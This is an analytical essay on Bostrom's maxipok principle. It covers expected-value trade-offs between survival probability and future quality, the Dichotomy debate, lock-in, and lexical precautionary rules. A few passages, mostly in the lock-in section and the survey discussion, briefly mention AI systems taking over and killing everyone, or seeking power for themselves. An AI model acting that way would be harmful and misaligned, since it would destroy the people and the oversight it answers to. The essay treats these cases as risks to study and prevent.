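Risk aversion also strengthens the case for safety, as long as no surviving future is worse than extinction, because extinction removes the whole future while delay only shortens an enormous one. Suppose a chooser's utility is the square root of the future's total value, so that each additional good year matters less than the last. Raising P from 0.90 to 0.91 is then worth a delay of about 22 million years, twice as long as under risk neutrality.

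There is also a hidden assumption about how the future ends. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argues that the value of faster progress depends crucially on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If the end comes when the stars burn out, a delay costs d good years, as in the calculation above. If a mature civilization lasts for a fixed time and then dies out, a delay moves the end as well and costs none of those years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore rests on the assumption less favorable to his conclusion. (He allowed that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to want speed.)

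### The break-even condition

With catastrophe worth 0, option A has a higher expected value than option B exactly when P(A) × K(A) is greater than P(B) × K(B). Rearranged, the condition is

K(A) / K(B) > P(B) / P(A)

In the earlier example, P(B)/P(A) is 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022, so a conditional value about 2.2% higher than B's is enough to offset A's survival probability being two percentage points lower. A's conditional value is nearly 18% higher, at 91.1 compared with 77.4. If K stayed the same, A's probability of catastrophe could rise from 10% to almost 22% before B had the higher expected value.

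The condition compares ratios, so the same two percentage points matter more when survival is unlikely:

| Riskier option's P | Safer option's P | Higher K needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.0% |

Maxipok is therefore a better guide to expected value for people who think humanity is in great danger than for those who think it is fairly safe. If P is 0.99, removing all remaining risk is worth only as much as raising K by about 1%. If P is 0.50, it is worth as much as doubling K.

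If catastrophe has some other value L, the condition becomes

(K(A) − L) / (K(B) − L) > P(B) / P(A)

As L falls further below zero, the ratio on the left gets closer to 1, so the safer option wins more easily. Expected value switches from favoring A to favoring B when L falls below −540, on a scale where an excellent future is worth 100. Someone who thinks catastrophe would mean a future of terrible suffering might accept a figure that low, but anyone who thinks it would mean painless extinction, and values extinction at 0, has no such reason to prefer B.

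### Existential and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into two parts. The paper compares an action x with a baseline b, which is to waste the time or money at one's disposal. The difference in expected value is

P(x)K(x) − P(b)K(b) = (P(x) − P(b)) × K(b) + P(x) × (K(x) − K(b))

The first term on the right is the action's existential impact, the value gained or lost by changing the survival probability while K stays at its baseline value. The second is its trajectory impact, the value gained or lost by making the future better or worse if humanity avoids catastrophe.

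With B as the baseline, choosing A has an effect of

(0.90 − 0.92) × 77.39 + 0.90 × (91.11 − 77.39) = −1.55 + 12.35 = 10.8

A loses 1.55 points because catastrophe is more likely and gains 12.35 because the futures without catastrophe are better. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the loss, and so rejects A.

The same division shows how lopsided Bostrom's comparison was. Suppose a policy cuts existential risk by one percentage point and delays settlement by ten years. If the settled future would last a billion years, the existential impact is about a million times as large as the trajectory impact.

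*Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes "ensuring civilisational survival" from "effecting a positive trajectory change", but there survival means how long humanity's future lasts. In the division by P and K, the benefit of lengthening a future already free of catastrophe counts as trajectory impact, because it raises K.

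The division is partly arbitrary when an action changes both P and K a great deal. Suppose an action raises P from 0.5 to 0.9 and K from 20 to 80. Expected value rises from 10 to 72, a gain of 62. The formula counts 8 points of this as existential impact and 54 as trajectory impact. But we could just as well value the extra survival at the new K and the better future at the old P, and the parts would then be 32 and 30. The 24 points that switch parts exist only if both P and K improve. For A and B the corresponding amount is about 0.3, too small to affect which part is larger.

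### A strong world government

The table for A and B doesn't show why a safer option would lead to a worse future. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers one reason in a case called Strong World Government, in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone on Earth. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at all future times.

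Suppose humanity's survival probability is 0.99 without a world government and 1 with one, and the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the government and 0.95 if it survives with it. The expected value is then 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The difference of −0.04 is the sum of the government's existential impact, 0.01, and its trajectory impact, −0.05. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it makes survival more likely. Other existential risks do not change either ranking if they are independent and the same in both cases.

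The expected-value result depends on the loss being permanent. If the government's bad effects lasted for only part of the future, they would have to last for a fifth of it, or 200 million years out of a billion, to cancel the benefit. A thousand years of authoritarian rule would be terrible, but on this scale it would be a far smaller loss than a 1% risk of extinction. The example therefore depends on lock-in, and people disagree about whether anything short of an existential catastrophe could have effects that last so long.

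The result also depends on the danger from terrorism being limited to one century. Suppose instead that the 1% risk would return every century without a world government, and that almost all the value of the future lies further ahead. The chance of surviving six such centuries is about 0.94, already below 0.95, so expected value would favor the government too.

A regulator making a real decision of this kind would also have to ask whether the government might become a permanent tyranny bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If the chance of that were 2%, the government would reduce the survival probability from 0.99 to 0.98, and maxipok would reject it. The example rules this out by stipulating a loss of exactly 5%, which is fair in a thought experiment. But real proposals for a world government might carry this risk, so maxipok could give the right answer about many of them.

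### Exceptions to a rule of thumb

One coherent example is enough to refute an exact rule. Anyone who always maximizes expected value must reject the world government in this case, so they cannot also hold that the option with the higher survival probability is always better. This is awkward for an exact version of maxipok because Bostrom defended the rule by appealing to expected value. Someone who gives survival lexical priority can accept the world government, but they would also have to accept it if it halved the value of the future and lowered the risk by one in a million, provided that the halving was not itself a catastrophe.

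A commenter on *Against Maxipok* calls the rule a heuristic and distinguishes it from "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. The heuristic can remain useful even if counterexamples show that strong maxipok is false. Before giving up the heuristic, the commenter would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist.

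*Beyond Existential Risk* replaces Bostrom's wording with a claim about the decisions that matter most to the long-term future, rather than testing maxipok as a heuristic. The claim is that if an action is close to the best overall, it is also close to the best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. The commenter doubts that Bostrom would have accepted anything so strong. One invented case can't refute this claim either, because the claim is about the choices people really face. Most of the paper is about Dichotomy because, given some modest assumptions, the claim would follow from it.

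How rare the exceptions have to be depends on how well people can estimate K. Suppose a chooser knows every P, but their estimate of the ratio between two options' K values is always 10% too high or 10% too low, with equal probability. In some decisions, the survival probabilities are 0.92 and 0.90 and K is really 80 for both options. Maxipok always picks the right option in these decisions, while a chooser who tries to maximize expected value picks the wrong one half the time and loses 1.6 points each time, or 0.8 on average. In the remaining decisions, as in the one between A and B, K differs so much that the faulty estimates still lead to A, and following maxipok loses 10.8 points. On these figures, maxipok does better overall only if fewer than about 7% of the decisions are like the one between A and B.

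Nobody knows the real proportion, but there are reasons to think that estimates of K are much worse than this. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on LessWrong, describes a "foresight horizon", perhaps a thousand years away or much less, past which people can predict almost nothing about the effects of their actions. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. If everything else averages out, the best anyone can do is maximize the probability that humanity reaches the horizon in good shape. The post suggests that a good system for making collective decisions might also last.

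Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. If governments kept to such an agreement, it could do more good than a better rule that they rejected.

These defenses work best for someone who is choosing a general policy or has no idea how the options affect K. They are little help to a regulator who has good evidence that the safer option would make the future 5% worse and lower the risk by only one percentage point. That regulator has found an exception, and Bostrom allows for acting on exceptions by describing maxipok as a rule of thumb.

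## Whether surviving futures are nearly equal in value

Maxipok ignores K, which does no harm if K is roughly the same whatever people do now. The rule goes wrong only if futures without an existential catastrophe differ a lot in value and present choices can affect which one happens. Philosophers disagree about both conditions.

### Trajectory changes

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with only some of the alternatives open to an altruist. Curing a child's blindness helps the child and may also speed up economic development very slightly. Bostrom had good arguments that such benefits are small next to the loss of the whole future. But an action may also cause a lasting change in how the world develops, which Beckstead called a "trajectory change". Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and Beckstead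 saw no general argument that smaller trajectory changes must be less worthwhile.

If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mainly made it arrive sooner. The US Constitution could easily have been different, and because it is hard to amend, its wording still affects American government. Beckstead thought that values, social norms and political systems in the far future might depend on present events in the same way. He agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future one-millionth better. But which problem is better to work on also depends on how hard each is to solve and how many people are already trying. He proposed the broader aim of making the path-dependent aspects of the far future go as well as possible.

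Bostrom replied that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it says only "do what is best", which is true and useless. He pointed out that getting permanently stuck in a radically inferior state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so maxipok covers many trajectory changes. He added that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely futures divide into "very good ones and very bad ones", with few in between. He thought extinction fitted this division well, and that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. But he accepted that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary continuously, with continuous effects on the value of the outcome.

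### Dichotomy

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into a precise claim called Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life originating from humans makes to the value of the universe is either close to zero or close to a single high value, with little probability in between, and nothing anyone does can move a future outside these two clusters.

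The choice between options A and B shows how Dichotomy would rescue maxipok. Let the mediocre future be worth m instead of 60. Then

EV(A) = 0.20m + 70

EV(B) = 0.52m + 40

and B has the higher expected value when m is above 93.75. If m is 98, the mediocre future is nearly as good as the excellent one, and maxipok and expected value both select B. If m is 2, the mediocre future is itself a catastrophe, so both rules select A. They disagree only if the mediocre future is good enough to be acceptable but worth less than 93.75, and under Dichotomy hardly any futures are like that.

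To derive Maxipok from Dichotomy, MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions, which they call fairly innocuous and do not dispute. One is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophic cluster. The other is that moving a future within its cluster matters very little compared with moving it to the other cluster.

Whether the differences in value among surviving futures are small enough to ignore depends on how much people can change the probability of survival. Suppose every surviving future is worth between 99 and 100, a catastrophic future is worth about 0, and the probability of survival is 0.90. Raising the value of all surviving futures from 99 to 100 adds 0.9 points of expected value, while cutting the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point adds only about 0.5. The differences among surviving futures can therefore matter even when they are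 small compared with the gap between surviving and catastrophic futures.

Dichotomy seems implausible at first. If one person became permanent dictator of the world, the result could presumably be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted. But there are several arguments for Dichotomy, and MacAskill and Assadi don't think the matter is obvious.

### Convergence on the best society

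Bostrom's remark about good civilizations approaching the best course suggests one argument that surviving futures are nearly equal in value. MacAskill and Assadi interpret it as the view that any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while the rest escape, so none stay in between.

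Surviving futures would be nearly equal in value if they all converged on one kind of society, even a mediocre one. If cultural evolution, for example, drove every surviving civilization to the same state, K would be the same for every option, and maxipok would agree with maximizing expected value as long as that state was better than a catastrophe.

The main counterexample is an immortal dictator, who would be free of evolutionary pressure and might discover what is morally valuable but not care. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, the dictator could avoid learning the moral truth so as not to be changed by it. Societies without a dictator could also fail to discover what is good, prefer their own interests, or be unable to undo earlier decisions. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that evolutionary forces would make one outcome inevitable, because future people would probably understand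 those forces and could cooperate to resist them.

A more interesting argument for convergence starts from the way people spend money as they get richer. Suppose someone's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit of x matters less than the last, but g is roughly linear. For example, let U be 1,000 × ln(x) + 0.001y. This person cares a million times more about the first unit spent on themselves than about a unit spent on others. But once x reaches a million, another unit of either is worth the same, so everything above a million goes to doing good. With a trillion units to spend, this rather selfish person gives away 99.9999%. If future people are enormously rich, then, even weak moral preferences might determine how they use almost all resources.

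MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish preferences could be linear too, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems the way others collect stamps. Competition could have the same effect. A person who wants to be the richest stops wanting more wealth once they are, but if many people want to be the richest, no amount satisfies them all. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, as when a civilization might spend most of its resources on ever more temples to its favorite god.

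The argument gives some reason to expect future people to use most resources for moral purposes, but much less reason to expect them to have the same purposes. K would be nearly constant only if their purposes were at least roughly the same.

### An upper bound on value

Dichotomy might also hold if a near-best future is easy to achieve. This could be true if value has an upper limit and most surviving civilizations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi's example is a version of utilitarianism in which the value of an outcome is

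V = f(total wellbeing)

where f always increases but never exceeds some maximum. One such function is tanh. If total wellbeing is 3 on some scale, V is 0.995, and if it is 30, V is 1 to many decimal places. The second future contains ten times as much wellbeing but is hardly any better.

The idea that surviving futures are nearly equal in value is attractive when one imagines a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with little suffering among animals or anyone else. MacAskill and Assadi report their intuition that people should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future would be.

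That intuition gives only weak support to Dichotomy, though. If extinction is worth 0, the intuition implies only that the best future is at most 1,000 times as good as the utopia. To show that the utopia has at least 90% of the best future's value, we would have to prefer it to a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction. Some people would, but that choice is much less obvious.

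The limit must also lie in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many surviving futures will fall well short of it. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, the future no longer offers the enormous gains that made existential risk so important. In the tanh example, a world with a total wellbeing of 0.3 has a value of 0.29 and can still gain most of the possible value, while one with a total of 3 has almost nothing left to gain.

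Whatever exists elsewhere counts toward the total, so the value of a human future depends on ancient societies and alien civilizations. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that these should affect what people ought to do today. Such populations could also mean that surviving futures are no longer nearly equal in value. If the rest of the universe contains a very large population, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range. A future with ten times as much wellbeing would then add about ten times as much value, as it would if value had no upper limit.

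Limits on badness are harder to accept than limits on goodness. Suppose the solar system is going to become a hell in which a huge number of beings live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone could create a technology that would either end civilization painlessly before this happened or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that badness scales with size in this way, and conclude that there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

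If goodness has an upper limit but badness doesn't, the values of bad futures don't cluster near zero, and making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could be the best thing to do. Survival itself might also have negative expected value. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit, a future that used all of them for suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Any probability above one in 10²² of such a future would then outweigh the hope of utopia, and promoting human extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends, might be one of the best options. Those who defend maxipok by appealing to bounded value can avoid this result by limiting badness too, but they must then accept that, past some point, torturing many more people makes almost no difference to how bad a future is.

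### The best uses of resources

A third argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a civilization either adopts it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. This argument requires neither convergence nor a limit on value.

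The precise version of "extremity of the best" compares two groups of likely future uses of resources. The better group contains the uses at least 90% as efficient as the best, and the other contains the ordinary uses that still produce some value. The claim is true if the ordinary group's average value is less than a thousandth of the better group's.

The comparison has to be between likely uses of matter, not all possible ones. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but we can infer little from that about what people will make. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

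The evidence on whether the best human experiences are far more intense than others is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too, which would make extreme peaks less likely. Both patterns could be true, since holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby even though holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

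MacAskill and Assadi also suggest imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten neutral years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years. Most people would probably prefer the ten good years, or at least be unsure, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times as good as the best they have had.

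People may be unable to imagine joy as intense as the worst pain. Humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may explain why terrible pain is easier to produce than great joy. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. The question is harder still if things other than pleasure matter, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

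This argument would also keep maxipok's wording but change what most people think it recommends. If only valorium matters, a free, rich and happy civilization that used its resources for anything else would have lost over 99.9% of its potential value. It would count as an existential catastrophe, much as a contented Earth that never settled space would under Bostrom's figures. Maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome would then mean trying to ensure that future people wanted to produce valorium, and preventing extinction would be only a small part of that.

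### Dividing the universe

The values of surviving futures need not cluster, even if valorium is far better than everything else, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If groups that produce valorium control 30% of all resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best one. The share could be any other percentage. MacAskill and Assadi point out that individuals might also divide their own resources, spending some on themselves, some on what is good and some on what they wrongly believe to be good.

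People might also be able to change the shares. If the best future is worth 100, P is 0.90 and the valorium groups have a 30% share, the expected value is 27. Raising their share to 31% adds 0.9 points, while raising P to 0.91 adds 0.3. Maxipok gives no weight to the increase in share, because a future with 30% of the possible value is presumably acceptable already and the change is not drastic.

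A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok* suggested that dividing resources among many groups would support Dichotomy instead, because the differences would average out. For example, if each of 10,000 equal groups has an independent 30% chance of producing valorium, the share of groups that produce it will nearly always be between 29% and 31%. Almost all surviving futures would then be about equally good, although far from the best.

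But what people do now could still affect where the cluster lies. If better moral education raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, almost every surviving future would be worth about 33% of the best instead of 30%. Dichotomy rules out such a shift. The reader's point therefore supports maxipok only if people today have no influence over values that many future groups will share.

The argument from bounded value is slightly stronger here, since even a modest share might bring the total close to the limit. But it works only if the remaining groups don't produce anything very bad, which matters especially if badness has no limit.

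### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually act as if it were false. Suppose that under one theory surviving futures are worth either 0 or 100, and under another their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If each theory has a 50% chance of being right, a surviving future has a 30% chance of being worth between 20 and 80, so the combined distribution doesn't have two sharp clusters.

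Such a person also needs to be very confident in Dichotomy before ignoring K. Suppose one action raises K by 4% if Dichotomy is false and has no effect if it is true, while another raises P from 0.90 to 0.91, which increases expected value by about 1.1% in either case. The first action is better unless the person is more than 72% sure of Dichotomy.

These calculations assume that the stakes are equally high whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures were vastly better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the calculation even if they were unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi consider this reply for each of the three arguments. Future people could ignore or avoid objective moral truths, so the existence of such truths might not make civilizations converge, even if it would make the stakes much higher. For bounded value, MacAskill and Assadi try several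 ways of putting rival theories on a common scale, and none makes the best future better on the bounded theory than on the unbounded one.

The reply works best for extremity of the best. On some of these scales, the best futures are much better if valorium is a thousand times as good as ordinary uses of resources. But then we must also consider theories on which it is 100,000 or ten billion times as good. Unless our confidence falls at least as fast as the claimed value rises, each theory outweighs the one before, and the expected value grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extravagant theories. Even if extremity of the best should guide our choices, resources might still end up divided.

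### Lock-in and persistence

A different defense of maxipok accepts that surviving futures vary in value but denies that people can do much about it. On this view, which MacAskill and Assadi call "persistence skepticism", the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade away. World wars, dictatorships and moral revolutions would matter no more in a billion years than the quarrels of ancient Egyptian dynasties do now.

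This would justify maximizing the probability that a civilization originating from humans survives, rather than following maxipok. An AI system that took over the world and killed everyone might carry on such a civilization, since humans would have created it. The rule would therefore give little reason to work on making AI systems share human goals, which Ord ranked as the top priority in *The Precipice*. Bostrom counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so he can't accept that only extinction has permanent effects.

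MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. It could happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Human rulers die and their successors have different ideas, but an AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that such a system could maintain the constitution indefinitely.

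Space settlement could also make particular values permanent. Star systems are so far apart that an attacker would struggle to hit specific targets, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defense is much easier than attack, the groups that first claim each system could keep it permanently and preserve their values there.

Earlier events could matter because they affect who is in charge when these technologies arrive. A dictator who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AGI before those run out.

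For any of this to rival extinction, the lock-in would have to be extraordinarily stable. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of falling each year would last a million years on average, which is 0.1% of a billion-year future. Making life 5% worse for that long would reduce the value of the whole future by only 0.005%. The yearly chance of the regime falling would have to be nearer one in a billion. Even an AI system that copied its goals perfectly would have to interpret them, over a billion years, in a great many situations that its designers never imagined.

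But defenders of maxipok can't easily dismiss stability on this scale. Their case for putting survival first usually assumes that humanity could last for billions of years, which requires an equally tiny yearly risk of ruin. A civilization that could keep itself safe for that long could perhaps preserve its constitution too. Preventing extinction does have one clear advantage as a goal for altruists, because extinction lasts without anyone having to maintain it.

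### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended maxipok as a heuristic in his comments on *Against Maxipok*, which are collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi made their task too easy by choosing a very strong version of maxipok. In his view, that version needs a very strong version of Dichotomy to support it, which was implausible from the start.

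Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more attractive. He thinks most lock-ins that would predictably harm the long-term future would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without any lock-in. These would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as an equal division of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

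Suppose, for example, that lock-ins that destroy 95% of the future's value have a total probability of 9%, and lock-ins that destroy 30% have a probability of 1%. The expected losses are 8.55% and 0.3% of the future's value, so someone who follows maxipok focuses on about 97% of the expected loss. This strongly supports maxipok as a rough guide, but the best available action could still be one that reduces the other 3%, for the reason Beckstead gave. Halving the probability of the milder lock-ins would save 0.15% of the future's value in expectation, while cutting the probability of the severe ones by a tenth of a percentage point would save 0.095%.

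Cotton-Barratt objects more strongly to the shorter forum post than to the full paper, in which MacAskill and Assadi are open about replacing Bostrom's rule. He also complains that they recommend other priorities without showing that these would do more good than following maxipok. By early February 2026, neither author had replied under his main comment.

Cotton-Barratt seems right about Bostrom, whose reply to Beckstead treated the usefulness of the concept of existential risk as a matter of degree and never claimed that there were only two kinds of future. But the paper's arguments still matter for the weaker claim. Cotton-Barratt himself mentions divided resources as the exception, and if the universe is likely to end up divided, his "most" may no longer be true.

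### Survival against quality

Effective Altruism Forum users had already debated the broader issue for a week in March 2025. The statement they debated, recorded in *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), was that additional work does more good by making extinction less likely than by improving the "futures where we survive".

This differs from the question of whether to follow maxipok, because many existential catastrophes don't involve extinction. In the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, Cotton-Barratt wrote that work on existential risk from AI is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, because AI systems would carry on even if all humans died. He thought this work most deserved attention, so he disagreed with the statement. Someone could therefore vote for improving the futures in which we survive over making survival more likely, and still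 follow maxipok.

The same ambiguity affects the probabilities that MacAskill gave in a 2026 forum comment. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at below 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization at above 50%. He thought the second figure would be lower for events whose effects people could predict. But the second category includes AI takeovers and permanent tyrannies, which people following maxipok would also try to prevent. The figures are a good argument against caring only about extinction, but they are little help in estimating how much value depends on changes too small to count as catastrophes.

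In August 2025, between the debate and the paper, MacAskill published a series of essays called *Better Futures*. *No Easy Eutopia*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the series, denies that a near-best future is easy to achieve. If that is right, it counts against convergence and a low upper limit on value, but not against extremity of the best, on which near-best futures are also hard to achieve and most others are nearly worthless.

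According to a post collected under *Existential Choices Debate Week*, participants kept asking what anyone could do to improve the future besides ensuring humanity's survival. The forum user jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, thought the debate had little practical point because few projects predictably help with one of these aims and not the other.

*Beyond Existential Risk* lists some candidates. Governments could add clauses to major treaties that require future generations to renew them, or temporarily ban claims on resources in space. Campaigners could try to prevent a single country or company from controlling AGI, or encourage wide moral discussion before any permanent decisions. Some of these would also make a catastrophe less likely. Spreading control of AGI, for instance, lowers the risk of a permanent dictatorship, so a follower of maxipok might support it anyway.

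There are signs of a similar overlap in what people working on these problems consider urgent. MacAskill surveyed participants at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, and they ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, AI systems that seek power for themselves second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and they may not have been typical. Their top two concerns could both lead to existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense. The rules for claiming distant stars are a better test of whether K deserves separate attention, because a somewhat unfair division could last for billions of years without being a catastrophe. The survey's participants ranked space governance last of nine.

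## Combining a low probability of catastrophe with a good future

Maxipok ignores differences in value among surviving futures, which matter if people can influence which one happens. A chooser who wants both safety and a good future can't simply maximize both. The essay *Risk and Uncertainty* points out that someone who maximizes expected utility usually can't also maximize the probability of a gain. Options A and B are an example, since A has the higher expected value and B the higher survival probability. An amended rule therefore has to specify how much safety to give up for a better future.

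### Expected value as a tie-breaker

The simplest amendment is to apply maxipok first and use expected value only if the options have the same probability of catastrophe. Chipman's investor follows a rule of this kind. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, states it using two utility functions. The first, u₁, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. For each option, the chooser calculates

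EU₁ = Σ Pr(state | option) × u₁(outcome)

EU₂ = Σ Pr(state | option) × u₂(outcome)

The option with the higher EU₁ is better, and if the options tie on EU₁, the one with the higher EU₂ is better. EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, so comparing EU₁ first favors the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, as maxipok does.

Options B and E carry the same risk, but E offers a better chance of an excellent future. The second comparison breaks their earlier tie, and the amended rule selects E because its expected value is 84 and B's is 71.2.

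But exact ties are rare. Suppose option M has a 0.080001 probability of catastrophe and otherwise always leads to an excellent future, so its expected value is about 92. The amended rule still selects B, even though B's expected value is more than 20 points lower and its probability of catastrophe is lower by only one in a million. It would also select B if M's excellent future were worth a million instead of 100.

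If the riskier option offers only present benefits, even a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of existential catastrophe is a good reason to reject it. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) cites an estimate by Bostrom that the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, far more than any benefit to people alive today. This argument doesn't work against M, because M improves the same enormous future that a catastrophe would destroy.

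### Why the amended rule violates continuity

Imagine a choice between a certain mediocre future, worth 60, and a gamble with a probability p of catastrophe and otherwise an excellent future, worth 100. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if

100(1 − p) > 60

which is true when p is below 0.40. A more cautious person might take it only if p were below 1%, or below one in a billion. Continuity requires only that some positive p be small enough. Under the amended rule no positive p is small enough, although the chooser would gladly take the excellent future if p were exactly zero.

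Expected utility theory needs continuity because it gives each outcome a single finite number. The expected loss from the gamble is p multiplied by the gap between an excellent future and a catastrophe, so it shrinks toward zero as p does. The gain, which is the gap between an excellent future and a mediocre one, stays the same. The gamble is therefore the better choice once p is small enough, whatever finite numbers the chooser picks.

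Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad would prevent this, but Tarsney notes that large and small risks of catastrophe would then tie, as Smith's three medicines do. "Lexical utilities" avoid the tie by giving each outcome two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and comparing u₂ only when options tie on u₁. They satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity.

Most people accept some risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of AI research, which most people support because of benefits such as fewer traffic deaths, even though many scholars warn that it could cause an existential catastrophe. He finds the view that such trade-offs are never acceptable too implausible to take seriously.

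The compromise of ignoring small differences in risk led to circular preferences among options F, G and H, and Stefánsson proves that the problem is general. Suppose someone always prefers the safer option when the difference in risk is large enough, but sometimes accepts a smaller increase in risk for a large enough benefit. Starting from a fairly safe option, they can accept one small increase after another, each with its own benefit, until the total increase is large. They then prefer the first option to the last, even though they preferred each new option to the one before it. Stewart extends related results to people who can't compare every pair of outcomes or probabilities, so defenders of precaution can't easily avoid the problem by appealing to deep uncertainty.

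### The dispute over lexical utilities

The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches avoid these circles by giving up continuity. They interpret the precautionary principle as a rule to maximize lexical utility, so no benefit justifies increasing the probability of catastrophe.

Stefánsson replies that their model requires a sharp line between catastrophic and other outcomes. He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown, at most x − 1 extra patients will need intensive care, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives and predicts x patients, the number that counts as a catastrophe. Because this expert might be right, the lexical rule implies that no economic gain, however large, could now justify staying open, even though one more patient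 can hardly matter that much.

Making the line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes vague doesn't help. If one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, the government can accept one more patient for a further economic gain, then another, until the number is clearly catastrophic. It should then prefer the policy it started with, so its preferences are cyclic. If it instead treats borderline options as impermissible, it may have no permissible option.

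A similar problem arises with existential catastrophe, because a loss of potential can be more or less drastic. If the threshold for existential catastrophe is a 90% loss of expected value, a future that loses 89.9% is acceptable, but no benefit could justify the slightest extra risk of one that loses 90.1%. Stefánsson allows that extinction may be different in kind from near-extinction, but a lexical rule then still has a problem with small probabilities. The physicists who started the Large Hadron Collider could not be certain that it would not destroy the Earth, so a lexical rule would have required them to abandon it, whatever they expected to learn.

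Bartha and DesRoches offer a practical defense, which Stefánsson quotes. People sometimes have to act without probabilities and utilities precise enough to calculate expected utility. Within the realistic range of both, they may also choose as if no benefit were large enough to justify a higher probability of catastrophe. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Steel and Bartha, extends the model to cases with several possible catastrophes. If these are equally bad and more than one could happen, the chooser minimizes the expected number. If the first catastrophe would make everything after it irrelevant, as extinction might, the chooser minimizes the probability that any happens.

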